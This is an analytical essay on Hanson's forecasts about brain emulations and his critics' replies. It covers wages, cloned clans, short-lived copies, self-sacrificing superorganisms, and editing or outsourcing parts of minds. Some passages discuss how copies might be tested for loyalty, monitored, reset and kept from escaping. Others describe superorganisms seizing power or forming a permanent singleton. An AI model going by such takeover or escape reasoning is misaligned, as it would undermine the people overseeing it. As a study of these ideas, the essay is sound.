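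Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (Extropy, 1994) describes a contract lawyer who is already an emulation and doesn't much mind whether there are more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would have to start from scratch because the original would keep her job, spouse and belongings. She agrees because she thinks the copy could earn enough as a lawyer to have a life worth living. If wages are high enough, she would agree even if the copy had to borrow the money for its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, but each one lowers lawyers' pay a little, and she stops only when pay reaches the least she would want a copy to live on.

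Suppose that hardware costs $5 an hour, that this lawyer stops making copies once pay falls to $20 an hour, and that an equally good lawyer is willing to work for $6 and keeps making copies until pay falls that far. Once pay drops below $20, the first lawyer's copies can no longer find work on terms they would accept. There are then more contract lawyers than ever, and nearly all of them are copies of the second lawyer.

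Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that nearly all wages would be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once companies had scanned about 1,000 people to compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful tweaks. Extra pay for talent would mostly disappear, since the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as anyone else. Firms that now limit their use of lawyers because lawyers cost more than janitors would hire more of them.

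These forecasts depend on two conditions that Hanson sets out in a passage Caplan quoted on Econlib. Enough emulations must be willing to copy themselves, and they must not band together to keep wages up. Caplan thought that Malthus's model had failed badly for biological humans but would apply well once people could copy minds like software. He and Hanson agree on what would happen to wages but disagree about what sort of worker would earn them.

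Emulations in this kind of poverty would not be hungry or cold, because a comfortable virtual room costs little to simulate. But Hanson says in the book's *Introduction* that most emulations could barely afford to exist while working at least half of their waking hours.

### A thousand originals

When copying is cheap, an employer has little reason to hire the second-best person for a job. Hanson expects strong competition to leave most work to copies of about 1,000 people, whom he compares to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. He told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that the first people emulated would probably be software engineers and lawyers at the peak of their careers, since many customers want their skills. Companies would soon prefer younger, more adaptable people. Because the first scans would destroy the brain, he expects companies to ask parents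 for permission to scan promising children.

The figure of 1,000 is a rough guess, and Hanson considers a variation with many more successful originals. If jobs need very different talents, or employers value new ideas, more originals might succeed. But even 100,000 originals would be only about one in 80,000 people now alive.

Hanson calls the copies of one person a clan. If a trillion emulations came from 1,000 people, the average clan would have a billion members. He expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. A clan would pay damages for its members' wrongdoing, so it would regulate their behaviour to protect its money and reputation. It could also advise them using the records of millions of nearly identical lives. For example, an emulation wondering whether to marry a colleague could find out how marriages between other copies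 of the same two people had gone.

Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams whose members come from different clans and work well together. Team members would socialise mainly with one another and often retire together. He thinks emulations would feel secure enough in their clan identity to care more about their particular job and team.

### Short lives and fast ones

Most emulations alive at any moment would be what Hanson calls spurs. An emulation would begin its working day by making copies of itself. Each copy would do one task, often lasting about an hour of its own time, and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, because the hardware would not have to support resting workers. However, nobody would remember what a deleted spur had learned.

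Hanson expects a spur to see its ending as a choice about what to remember, much as someone might forget part of a party after drinking too much. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book in Reason, doubts that this would be so easy and sees a huge potential source of conflict, because each spur would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. A spur with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to plan an escape, according to the review, but that gives no reason to think it would be content.

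Emulations could run from a million times slower than people to a million times faster, at a cost proportional to their speed. Hanson takes 1,000 times human speed as typical, with managers running faster so that they can coordinate more people. A typical emulation with a robot body would be about two millimetres tall, because a body must be smaller to feel natural to a faster mind. An emulation that retired from 1,000 times human speed to human speed would cut its cost of living by a factor of 1,000.

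Hanson expects the economy to double about once a month, based on how quickly factories might reproduce themselves and on earlier jumps in growth when people took up farming and then industry. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a month as about 83 years, so the change would seem slow to them. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan finds this growth rate far-fetched and says that zoning laws and shortages of key resources would prevent it. Caplan is right that the evidence is thin, since Hanson's historical pattern rests on very few transitions. Slower growth would delay a large emulation population but would not remove the incentive to copy the best workers.

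### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that one type of emulation leaves 10% more copies per generation than the rest, and that its copies inherit whatever gives it this advantage. If the type makes up a share p of the population, its odds are p/(1 − p). These odds multiply by 1.1 each generation:

odds after n generations = starting odds × 1.1ⁿ

A type that starts as 1 emulation in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999. If those odds grow by 10% each generation, the type reaches half the population after ln 999 / ln 1.1, or about 72.5, generations. It therefore becomes the majority in the 73rd generation, and it reaches 99% about 48 generations later.

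For biological humans, 73 generations take about 2,000 years. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could complete that many in less than a month if each generation lasted one year of their own time. A generation here is the time a lasting copy takes to produce lasting copies of its own, so spurs don't count. The table uses the same speed and generation length.

| Extra copies per generation | Generations from 1 in 1,000 to half | Time on an ordinary calendar |
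|---|---|---|
| 1% | 695 | About 8 months |
| 10% | 73 | 27 days |
| 50% | 18 | About a week |
| 100% | 10 | About 4 days |

Copying also passes on traits more reliably than biological reproduction does. A hardworking couple may have a lazy child, but a copy of a hardworking emulation starts out exactly as hardworking as its source. Copies also inherit what their source has learned, so if years of office work have made an emulation more patient, every later copy begins with that patience. Hanson expects trainers to give many copies varied experiences early in their careers, then make further copies of those that turned out best, which would spread successful habits without anyone having to edit a mind.

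Diligence is the most obvious trait for selection to favour, but the result would not necessarily be people who never stop working. Hanson argued in Extropy that selection would favour whatever gave a line of copies the highest long-term return, including spending on leisure if it made the copies more productive. It would remove pleasures that cost more than they earned. An emulation might keep its love of walking because walks helped it think, while copies of someone who loved an expensive hobby that didn't help their work would be less likely to be hired.

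Willingness to be copied would also spread, since people who refused would leave no copies, but only up to a point. Hanson expects people who copied themselves just for company to multiply at first but decline later, because they would make more copies than there was work for and lose money. Lenders would speed up this selection by financing the capable people with the most extreme and adaptable values, because they would be the most likely to repay.

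How much selection this would take depends on how many people are willing at the start. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) suggests that emulations might come from people selected because they would enjoy a position much like slavery. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of the relevant chapter, one commenter called it fanciful to select for people who would donate everything to an employer. The commenter thought it would be enough to find people who would accept their copies being low-paid, perhaps a large share of the population. Another replied that egoists who don't identify with their copies would agree to almost anything on the copies' behalf.

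An egoist like that would be a poor source of spurs. Someone who cares only about their own future can readily approve a copy that will last an hour, but the copy is just as selfish and has only an hour to live. Selection for spur work would therefore favour people who would accept deletion even when they were the copy. Hanson predicted in 1994 that people who saw the loss of a recent copy as forgetting would outcompete those who saw it as death. If spurs halve the cost of a job, and this lets willing people leave twice as many lasting copies per generation as unwilling people, the willing group would grow from 1 in 1,000 to half the population in ten generations.

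A few traits could survive even if no one could act on them. Hanson thought the wish for children might be the hardest value to change. But new children would be a poor investment when employers could copy trained adults. Copies of a person who wanted children would still want them, but those who spent their earnings raising a child would leave fewer copies than those who put up with the disappointment.

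### Would the winners be like robots?

Caplan expected employers to copy robot-like people, which would leave emulations little different from other AI. In a later post, he argued that most emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He expected most people, and therefore the law, to deny that emulations were human. The first owners could then choose docile people to copy and decide how to treat the copies.

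In his most original argument, Caplan argues that copying would remove a selfish reason employers have not to rely on force. Employers today don't know exactly how much a worker is capable of, but an owner of emulations could find out by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives, and seeing what they achieved. The owner could then threaten every other copy with pain if it did less. He doubts that workers bred for docility would organise a rebellion.

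Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would kill the people scanned, so unless companies murdered people for their brains, those people would be volunteers who expected decent treatment. This is a good objection to Caplan's account of how emulations would begin, but later owners might break the promises that persuaded the volunteers.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson also questioned whether Caplan's methods would work. Research on motivation suggests that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical labour, and they don't explain the success of the most productive people alive. Caplan's counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed. Hanson noted that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was usually unproductive. He allowed that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hardworking than people today, but past workers have varied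 a lot in both respects. Historians have no trouble understanding the American, French and German men who worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answered Scott Alexander's fear that competition would strip away whatever distracted emulations from work. He argued that much of what looks like a distraction may help people work. Breaks make even motivated workers more productive, a wandering mind can notice a problem that nobody asked it to look for, and people who attend to office politics often do better than those who only finish their tasks.

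The two economists tried to measure how much of the book depended on this dispute. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan, who had expected at least 90% of the details to be wrong, lowered his figure to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 19 judgments he considered fair to score, of which 12 (63%) went against him. Six of those 12 came from Caplan's belief that emulations would be like robots. If those six had not gone against Hanson, the figure would be 31%. The exercise shows how much the forecasts depend on who gets copied, but two friends scoring a few pages cannot settle which of them is right.

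Neither side's evidence quite fits, because studies of productivity describe ordinary workers, while employers choosing originals could search the whole world for one person who was both brilliant and obedient. If talent follows a bell curve and is unrelated to docility, the most talented person among 8 billion would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average. Employers who insisted on a degree of docility found in 1 person in 1,000 could still choose from 8 million people, the best of whom would be about 5.2 standard deviations above average. They would lose some talent but still get someone extraordinary. They would lose more if obedience makes people less inventive, as Hanson suspects.

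Employers would probably choose differently for different jobs. A company that needed bookkeepers might copy the obedient candidate, while one that needed a new drug might put up with an awkward genius. Even Caplan's humble workaholics would come from human brains, so they would remember their childhoods and still have the mechanisms that made their originals bored or fond of a friend. Someone watching them work might see little difference from other AI. The reasons for thinking that emulations are conscious would apply equally to them, but their lives would be much less appealing as a continuation of ours.

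### Copies that sacrifice themselves

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour a relaxed attitude to deletion, and expected it also to produce superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members would give up their lives for the group's shared aims.

The first advantage of such a group is productivity. An emulation that works for 12 hours and rests for 12 uses a whole day of hardware for half a day's work. If managers save its state when it is rested and start a fresh copy every hour, the same hardware does 24 hours of work without the emulation getting tired. Shulman thought using the saved peak state might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. But every copy has to accept deletion at the end of its shift, and a copy that cared mainly about itself would rather escape.

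The group could also improve its teaching by putting thousands or millions of copies through different lessons, testing them all, starting the next round from the best, and deleting the rest. Members would have to accept that most of them would fail. Shulman adds that a group could experiment on the minds themselves in the same way, which the next section covers.

If a highly trained emulation copied itself as often as it could, its wages would fall to subsistence and leave nothing to pay for the training. Software companies rely on copyright to stop copying from driving down their prices, but copyright would be hard to enforce when the product was also a person who might run away. Members of a loyal group, or superorganism, would hold back from making extra copies because they wanted the group to do well, so the group could keep the profits from its training.

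Shulman did not think such loyalty would require a strange new kind of person. Someone who accepts Parfit's view of survival could see deletion as a small loss when other copies remain. A soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would have a reason to encourage loyalty among them. If A makes B and C and cares equally about both, A will usually get more of what it wants when they care about each other.

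A group could check copies for loyalty by putting them through psychological tests and staged situations, and by monitoring the software as it ran. Testing one copy would reveal a lot about all the others made from the same saved state. Copies could still change with experience, so Shulman proposed deleting each one after a short period of work and replacing it with a fresh copy from that state, which would have the same motives the group had already tested.

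Once wages were near subsistence, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid independent emulations for hardware. A country could ban superorganisms, but if economies doubled every few weeks, it might soon fall far behind a country that allowed them. Shulman also imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. This would be a catastrophe for independent people, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies on captured hardware, so it might be willing to strike.

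The loyalty that makes a superorganism dangerous could also help keep the peace. A government could staff its police and civil service with copies, perhaps one for every resident, that never drifted from their original values. They might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or defend a liberal constitution, or they might run a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Two rival governments could also use joint teams of inspectors to check a treaty, let the inspectors send only short public messages, and regularly reset them so that they carried no secrets home.

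Shulman thought arrangements like these could lead to a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could stop a competitive race that might otherwise eliminate everything people value, but it could also impose terrible values permanently. Shulman recommended choosing and testing the earliest emulations carefully, because the first superorganisms might decide what everyone else could do.

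### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values take a lot of resources to maintain and that emulations could get most of the benefits without them. Organisms and human institutions achieve strong loyalty within a body or a team, but much less across a species or a nation. He doubted that a mind's values are like a small file that engineers could store once and use everywhere. As parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting every change could take a lot of work.

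His most specific objection concerns learning. Suppose a clan assigns one copy to tax law and another to bridge design, and each spends twenty years becoming an expert. Without a way to merge their minds, the clan cannot make one copy that knows everything both have learned. It could replace them with fresh copies of a common ancestor to preserve loyalty, but it would lose their expertise, while keeping the experts would mean accepting that their values may have changed over those twenty years.

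Hanson thought contracts would solve most of the remaining problems more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that a copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its way. Farmers have long lived under similar pressure without sharing their neighbours' aims. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, and applying those rights within a clan would cost little more. Hanson accepted that copies with the same training would coordinate somewhat better, but saw no reason for such groups to grow until they covered the world.

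A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that it matters which values the members share. A million copies who all put the individual first would make a poor superorganism, while a group whose members put its orders above their own lives could work even if they disagreed about everything else. This answers part of Hanson's argument, since such a group could tolerate a good deal of change in its experts' opinions as long as its members kept this commitment.

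In both Hanson's and Shulman's accounts, most copies live briefly and accept being deleted, and the two differ mainly on why. Hanson thinks copies would keep their side of a bargain, while Shulman thinks they would care about the group. A bargain may be enough for office work, where a copy that breaks it does the firm little harm. It is less reliable when a copy could gain a great deal by breaking it, as a guard with access to weapons could.

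Hanson's argument about learning is also strongest for jobs that require invention. Police officers, soldiers and inspectors may need to learn less on the job, and a ruler might accept a less inventive police force if it were perfectly loyal. Competition between firms could therefore produce many clans and very few true superorganisms, while governments still used resets to create the loyal forces Shulman feared.

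### Human minds in an inhuman society

Hanson expects nearly all emulations to have psychological traits near the range of human variation. He thinks they would be more conscientious, agreeable and religious than people today, and less neurotic, sexual and afraid of death. Each of these traits exists in people today, but no human society has consisted entirely of people who combined them. Neither ordinary people nor brilliant people who could not bear to be copied would have a place in the society he describes.

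Some of the change would come from circumstances, since the same person might be stricter when poor. Hanson argues that farming societies used religion and pressure to conform to make people work in ways that did not come naturally, and that wealth has since let people relax. If emulations were poor, he expects they would return to values closer to farmers', with more respect for hierarchy and hard work.

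Emulations could grow older than any human has. Hanson expects most to be at their most productive age, somewhere between 50 and a few centuries of their own time. Nobody knows what two hundred years of memories would do to a human mind, even an unedited one. Hanson thinks emulations would eventually become too inflexible to compete and would have to retire or end.

Copying could also produce a society in which very few emulations remember heartbreak or depression, though each could still experience them. Hanson suggests that when an emulation became depressed or lovesick, its clan might go back to a version saved before the trouble began. People who have recovered from grief often understand it in others, and a population restored in this way would have lost much of that understanding.

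Memories would give a misleading picture of working life too. Suppose an emulation spends 4 hours of a 16-hour day planning and the other 12 resting, and makes 50 spurs that work for an hour each. Together they live through 66 hours, of which 54 (82%) are work. But only the original will remember the day, and it will remember working for just a quarter of it. Each of the next day's spurs will start with the same pleasant memories.

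Hanson says that most emulations would think it good to be an emulation, and he may well be right. Employers would have chosen people who enjoyed hard work, and anyone who thought such a life wasn't worth living could have refused to be copied. But because of this selection, the survivors' contentment would be weak evidence of whether the rest of us would want to live as they do.

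## Would competing emulations have reason to change how they think?

Selection could fill a society with copies of a few unusual people without altering anyone's mind. But an emulation is a program, so its owner, its clan or the emulation itself could alter it. Engineers could adjust its settings so that it needed less rest or kept a steadier mood, or remove parts that cost more to run than they added to its earnings. The emulation could also outsource part of its thinking to cheaper software that does not reproduce the brain.

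Some people would trust competition to favor the good changes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, calls this the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that all is for the best. Its supporters can point out that evolution began with simple replicators and produced minds, language and reason, and that culture has since made people richer, healthier and better informed.

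Bostrom replies that this success may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life began, it died out before producing observers. Observers would exist only on the remaining 0.1%, and all of them would look back on a long history of progress. Since we would find such a history behind us whether life's success was likely or very unlikely, it is no evidence that the success was likely. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence, and Bostrom was more cautious when he repeated the argument in *Superintelligence*, concluding only that the record may offer "scant support" for optimism.

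Bostrom also argues that even a reliable trend can end when conditions change. Traits that helped hunter-gatherers may not help a program that has to pay for its own hardware. Winning a competition doesn't make something better, either. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that progress. Bostrom thinks we have no good reason to be confident that competition won't ruin the future, though he doesn't predict that it will.

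### Adjusting the settings

Hanson expects engineers to find small useful changes to emulations long before they understand how a mind works. Emulations don't need sex to reproduce, for example, so he thinks some might suppress their desire for it, though he expects sex and romance to remain in demand. Scott Alexander replied in *Book Review: Age of Em* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) that he could suppress someone's desire for sex today with enough of the antidepressant Paxil.

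Alexander thinks software versions of drugs would be far more powerful than pills. Engineers could apply one to a single region of the brain and restore a saved copy if it went wrong. They could also test it on thousands of copies of the same person, some treated and some not. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* expected no shortage of volunteers, because some emulations facing starvation would agree to extensive experiments on their minds in return for little more than a promise that they would not be left in severe pain.

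One such change would be to remove the need for rest. Hanson cites research in which mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute, while rest restores it at about 1% a minute. A worker therefore needs about one minute of rest for every ten of work, and a tweak that removed this need would get about 10% more work from the same hardware. If all of that gain went into making copies, the tweaked emulations would grow from 1 in 1,000 to a majority in 73 generations, as in the earlier example. However, managers could get much of the benefit without editing anyone, by saving a rested emulation and starting a fresh copy for each short task. So the tweak would be worth most in jobs where the worker has to remember what happened last month.

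It is harder to guess which mood employers would choose. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that people may be more cheerful than is efficient, because cheerfulness once showed others that a person was healthy and well regarded. If so, engineers who tuned minds only for output would make them less cheerful. The most productive worker might be joyfully eager, and an economy of emulations could then be close to paradise. But the most productive worker might instead be anxious and fixed on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom imagines a worker on a steep treadmill who wishes never to have been born, and whose next break, more than 49 years away, will also be death. He offers this as a possibility that nobody can yet rule out.

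Alexander worries most about stimulants and the brain's reward centres. Stimulants help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health, which matter much less to a mind that has no body and can go back to a saved copy. An employer could keep every worker on a simulated dose and raise it whenever someone's thoughts drifted. Engineers could also stimulate the reward centres directly, which futurists call wireheading. Emulations that controlled this stimulation themselves could enjoy any amount of work, but if their employers controlled it, they might never want to think about anything except the current task, which Alexander considers more abject than slavery.

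None of these changes would remove a memory or a skill, and a functionalist would have little reason to doubt that the worker was still conscious. But the worker would lose the ordinary human ability to get bored, fall in love or decide that a job isn't worth doing. Some of this could happen before neuroscientists understand much more than they do now, since drugs already change people's drives.

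### Cutting what does not pay

Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) begins with an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman ran in 1967. He put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish to copy themselves again. The strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because it no longer had to do anything except reproduce.

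Sotala fears that the same could happen to minds. People evolved to tell stories, enjoy company and live as distinct individuals because these traits were useful under particular limits, including the inability to copy, merge or rewrite minds. As technology removes these limits, minds that drop these traits could multiply faster than minds that keep them.

The comparison is imperfect because Spiegelman gave the RNA everything it needed, whereas emulations would have to earn their hardware and would keep whatever helped them do so. RNA also changes through random copying errors, while copies of an emulation would be exact, so someone would have to choose each deletion. Tierra, a computer world built by the biologist Thomas Ray and mentioned by a commenter on Sotala's essay, may be a closer case. Ray's hand-written replicator soon evolved into shorter programs, and then into still shorter parasites,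 which ran their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own. An emulation that outsourced some of its functions would shrink in a similar way.

Bostrom calls his version of this future "All-Work-And-No-Fun". People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, food, friendship and parenthood for their own sake, because liking these things helped their ancestors or at least did them little harm. Competition in a new setting might instead favour endless dull work to improve "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output. Bostrom thinks most of what makes life valuable would then be gone, even if the workers were conscious.

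One objection is that people also evolved under competition, yet they spend a great deal of time on music and jokes. This could be partly because evolution is slow. For example, hardly anyone donates sperm or eggs, though people who wanted as many descendants as possible would. If society stopped changing, people might evolve a stronger wish for offspring or an instinctive dislike of contraception. Emulations could copy themselves almost instantly, so tastes that didn't suit their circumstances would not last nearly as long.

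But slowness cannot be the whole explanation, because people in the Pleistocene also made music and told jokes, and many animals put on displays that take a lot of energy. Biologists explain some displays as signals that are hard to fake. For example, only a healthy peacock can maintain a huge tail. Perhaps wit, music or even consciousness would survive among emulations as proof of ability.

Bostrom finds this hope hard to rule out but gives three reasons to doubt it. First, much display in nature serves courtship, and emulations would reproduce by copying instead. Second, emulations could prove their abilities using fewer resources. Banks trust a customer's bank statements more than an expensive watch, and an auditor could check an emulation's record, test it in a simulated situation or inspect its code. Third, the displays that survived might be worthless, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the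 Pacific Northwest competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth. *Superintelligence* adds that play mainly teaches young animals skills they will need later, and emulations could start work as trained adults.

Hanson partly agrees. He expects emulations to show off less than people do because they would be poorer and know one another better. But he also expects rituals to return, perhaps with more group singing, and emulations to go on telling stories. Singing that keeps a team together is still singing, but it would last only as long as it brought the team's members together. If enough members changed so that it no longer did, the rest would lose the practical reason to keep their own feeling for music.

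Engineers could also cut something useful by mistake. An obvious target is the default mode network, a group of brain regions that become more active when attention wanders. A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that it is not an evolutionary mistake, and that an active, social and creative person needs a well-trained one. The damage from removing it might not appear in an hour-long test, where the more focused worker would probably look better. It might take months to notice that the worker no longer had new ideas.

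### Outsourcing

People already outsource some of their thinking to calculators, maps and language models. But a person who uses a calculator keeps the brain tissue that can add, and feeding that tissue costs almost nothing. An emulation would have to pay for the computing behind every simulated neuron, so it would have a reason to stop running any it no longer needed for its work.

Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers" starts with people who upload themselves and make many copies. As neuroscience advances, engineers learn to isolate parts of an emulated mind, called modules, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard are easier to combine, so they earn more, which pushes everyone towards the standard. Emulations then ask why they should know arithmetic when they could buy time from "Arithmetic-Modules Inc.", or choose their own words when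 they could hire a professional language module. Eventually they hire executive modules to read their goals and manage their lives.

Some emulations would rather do their own thinking than outsource it. Bostrom compares them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. These emulations would be less efficient, and so would gradually lose ground to those that outsourced more.

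Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect human-sized bundles of abilities to be the most efficient. They might be if a mathematics module works well only with the language module it grew up with, and both need the right executive module, because outsourcing would then be almost useless. But human minds may be the best design only for brains made of slow cells inside a skull. Once engineers can copy modules at will and connect parts of different minds at high speed, other designs could be better. It might then be possible for single modules, vast colonies of them, or minds of human complexity with a completely different structure to earn a living, but not for minds like ours.

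Bostrom then asks whether we should care about such complexes for their own sake. Companies and nations are complex and contain conscious people, but we don't think a company itself feels anything, and we close one down without guilt when it stops being useful. Nor do we think a surgeon who removes faulty brain tissue to treat epilepsy harms the tissue. Bostrom thinks most of us would value the new complexes only if they could have conscious experiences. If they could not, a society might be far richer and cleverer than ours with nobody in it to benefit. In *Superintelligence* he calls this "a Disneyland without children". He stresses that a silicon mind could matter as much as any other, so replacing neurons with silicon would not be the disaster.

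*Superintelligence* repeats most of this scenario and adds that learned AI systems could lead to the same empty society without going through an emulation stage. It also suggests that pleasure and pain could disappear even where minds survived, because a complex artificial agent might work better with an explicit statement of its goals than with feelings that reward and punish it.

Both versions assume that a mind assembled from hired modules could lose consciousness. Biological theorists of consciousness would say it never had any. Functionalists would say it depends on what happens inside the modules. A group of modules might have experiences of its own, though perhaps not those of any recognisable person.

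Bostrom also distinguishes two ways of losing the competition. Humanlike minds might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive in the same numbers while everyone else grew, until they held a tiny part of the world's wealth. If a million humanlike emulations stayed at a million while a million heavy outsourcers doubled every month, only about 1 mind in 4,100 would be humanlike after a year, even if nobody had died. Bostrom counts this as a disaster too, because the outsourcers would have used resources that could have supported many more good lives. Someone who mainly wants humanity to continue could tolerate this outcome, but the humanlike minds would not be humanity's successors in the sense of holding its influence over the future.

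### What outsourcing would save

Suppose that an emulation replaces a fraction f of its computing with software that is k times cheaper to run. If its original running cost is 1, the new cost is

cost = (1 − f) + f/k

With f = 0.6 and k = 100, the cost is 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 times that of an unmodified emulation, so an employer could run about 2.5 such emulations for the price of one unmodified one.

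| Share of computing replaced | Cost if the software is 10 times cheaper | Cost if it is 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 (1.2 copies for the price of one) | 0.802 (1.2 copies) |
| 60% | 0.46 (2.2 copies) | 0.406 (2.5 copies) |
| 90% | 0.19 (5.3 copies) | 0.109 (9.2 copies) |
| 99% | 0.109 (9.2 copies) | 0.020 (50 copies) |

Programmers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up part of it. The part they leave alone limits the speedup. If an emulation keeps 40% of its original computing and replaces the rest with other software, it will still need at least 40% of the original computing, however efficient that software is.

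The pressure on an emulation to outsource its computing to cheaper software grows as it outsources more. An unmodified emulation that replaces 5% of its computing with software 100 times cheaper saves about 5% of its costs. One that has already replaced 90%, and then replaces another 5% of the original, saves about 45% of what it still pays, because nearly all of its remaining costs come from the part that still works like a brain.

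Falling wages would force emulations to give in to this temptation. If the hardware for a whole mind costs $5 an hour, an emulation that has outsourced 60% of its computing can run on about $2 an hour. Once enough emulations do this, pay for the job will fall towards $2 an hour, and an emulation that has kept its whole mind will not earn enough to cover its hardware.

The formula leaves out the cost of exchanging signals between hired modules and the rest of the mind, and the cost of fitting the modules to it. If these together cost c, running the emulation costs (1 − f) + f/k + c, and in the main example outsourcing stops saving money when c goes above 0.594. Bostrom refers readers here to the economists, beginning with Ronald Coase in 1937, who study why companies do some work themselves instead of buying it. Their usual answer is that making and enforcing deals also costs money.

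Outsourcing could also make the worker less productive. If the modified emulation did half as much work as before, it would cost 0.406/0.5, or 0.812, times as much per unit of work as the original, which is still a saving of 19%. It would have to lose about 60% of its output before the saving disappeared. Humanlike traits therefore have to be useful enough to justify the computing they need.

The fraction f is a poor measure of how much of a person remains. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. If every simulated neuron cost the same to run, replacing the cerebellum with software 100 times cheaper would cut the running cost to 20.8% of the original. The real saving might be much smaller, because most of the cerebellum's cells are tiny and receive only a few connections. A few people have lived without a cerebellum, and although they move and speak clumsily, nobody doubts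 that they are conscious. Emulations might therefore save a lot of money at first while losing little of what people care about, and then reach a point where every further saving meant losing some memory, feeling or judgement.

### Why change might be slow

Hanson expects emulations to stay humanlike mainly because he thinks brains are too tangled to redesign. He defended this view on a mailing list, in *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), by comparing brains to old financial software whose source code is lost. An engineer with dozens of such programs, each a mess of machine instructions, would find it very hard to extract a clean general design from them. Programmers struggle to tidy up old software even when they have the source code.

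Hanson's critic, Rafal Smigrodzki, thought the comparison misleading. He argued that brains organise themselves from a fairly small set of principles, so an engineer would need to understand only those. He also argued that brains are modular, since researchers can already use a few hundred electrodes and some software to bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and move a limb. He added that engineers working on an emulation would have access to the state of every cell. Hanson answered that one example does not show brains to be more modular than ordinary software, and that nobody knows whether a small number of principles is enough.

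Hanson is right that the limb experiment is thin evidence about redesigning a mind. But it is better evidence about outsourcing, because the researchers replaced part of the brain's work without understanding how the brain did it. Engineers could train a network to imitate a brain region using the signals going in and out of it. They would soon run short of recordings from a living brain, but they could put copies of an emulation through any number of situations, record every simulated neuron, and switch cells on and off to see what changed. Hanson's argument is therefore weaker against replacing parts of a mind than against rewriting it, though a tangled brain would still make replacement difficult, because the new part would have to send the right signals along a very large number of connections.

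Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that emulations might arrive before anyone understands them well enough to modify them substantially. But emulated researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would do a thousand years of thinking in one ordinary year, and could do many of their experiments on simulated brains without waiting for a laboratory. Even if they needed a long time to gain that understanding, the delay could be short for biological people.

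In Hanson's scenario, emulations might care less about art, sex or parenthood, and might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions, but they would be unlikely to lose any major human ability. Hanson expects the most deeply entrenched features to last longest, including those that people share with most mammals and those that support social life. They also include features that act as common standards, because anyone who dropped these would find it hard to work with others.

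In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson develops the point about standards by imagining an engineer at Microsoft in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016. The engineer should hope that Microsoft stays dominant, because contributions made to fit its systems will disappear if the world switches to someone else's. Human minds are a kind of system too, and offices, languages, laws and markets have developed to fit them. If emulations replaced human workers, designers would keep building for humanlike minds, and emulations would look for ways to take brain models apart and reuse the pieces. More human features would then end up in the software of the distant future.

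One reader asked Hanson what lasting influence horses had on transport, since they came between walking and cars. Another answered that horses' needs were so close to ours that people had not changed much to accommodate them. The comparison is a useful warning, because horses dominated land transport for thousands of years, yet engineers kept little of the horse when they built the car. The things that survived, such as roads, were those that suited cars.

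Alexander rejects the idea that emulations would go on falling in love and taking holidays. He thinks it resembles science fiction, which puts human pilots in starfighters because audiences want stories about people. If emulations came at all, he would expect their owners to drug and alter them until they were effectively inhuman. He imagines a battery company whose inventor wants to help humanity, whose workers support families, and whose chief executive wants a yacht. The company could replace all of them with software, and then sell only to other automated companies. If every company did the same, the economy could go on building mines, factories and spacecraft without any person benefiting. Alexander calls this the "Ascended Economy", and thinks emulations are an early stage of it.

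The critic's remark about science fiction does not count against Hanson's forecast, since a story that pleases readers could also be true. The critic's argument about competition is better. Hanson expects competition to remove inefficient companies, customs and workers, so he needs a special reason why it would leave the human mind unchanged. The difficulty of editing brains is one such reason, but it is a technical obstacle, and competition would reward anyone who overcame it. Hanson can reply that this would happen after the era he was trying to describe.

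### Competing with learned AI systems

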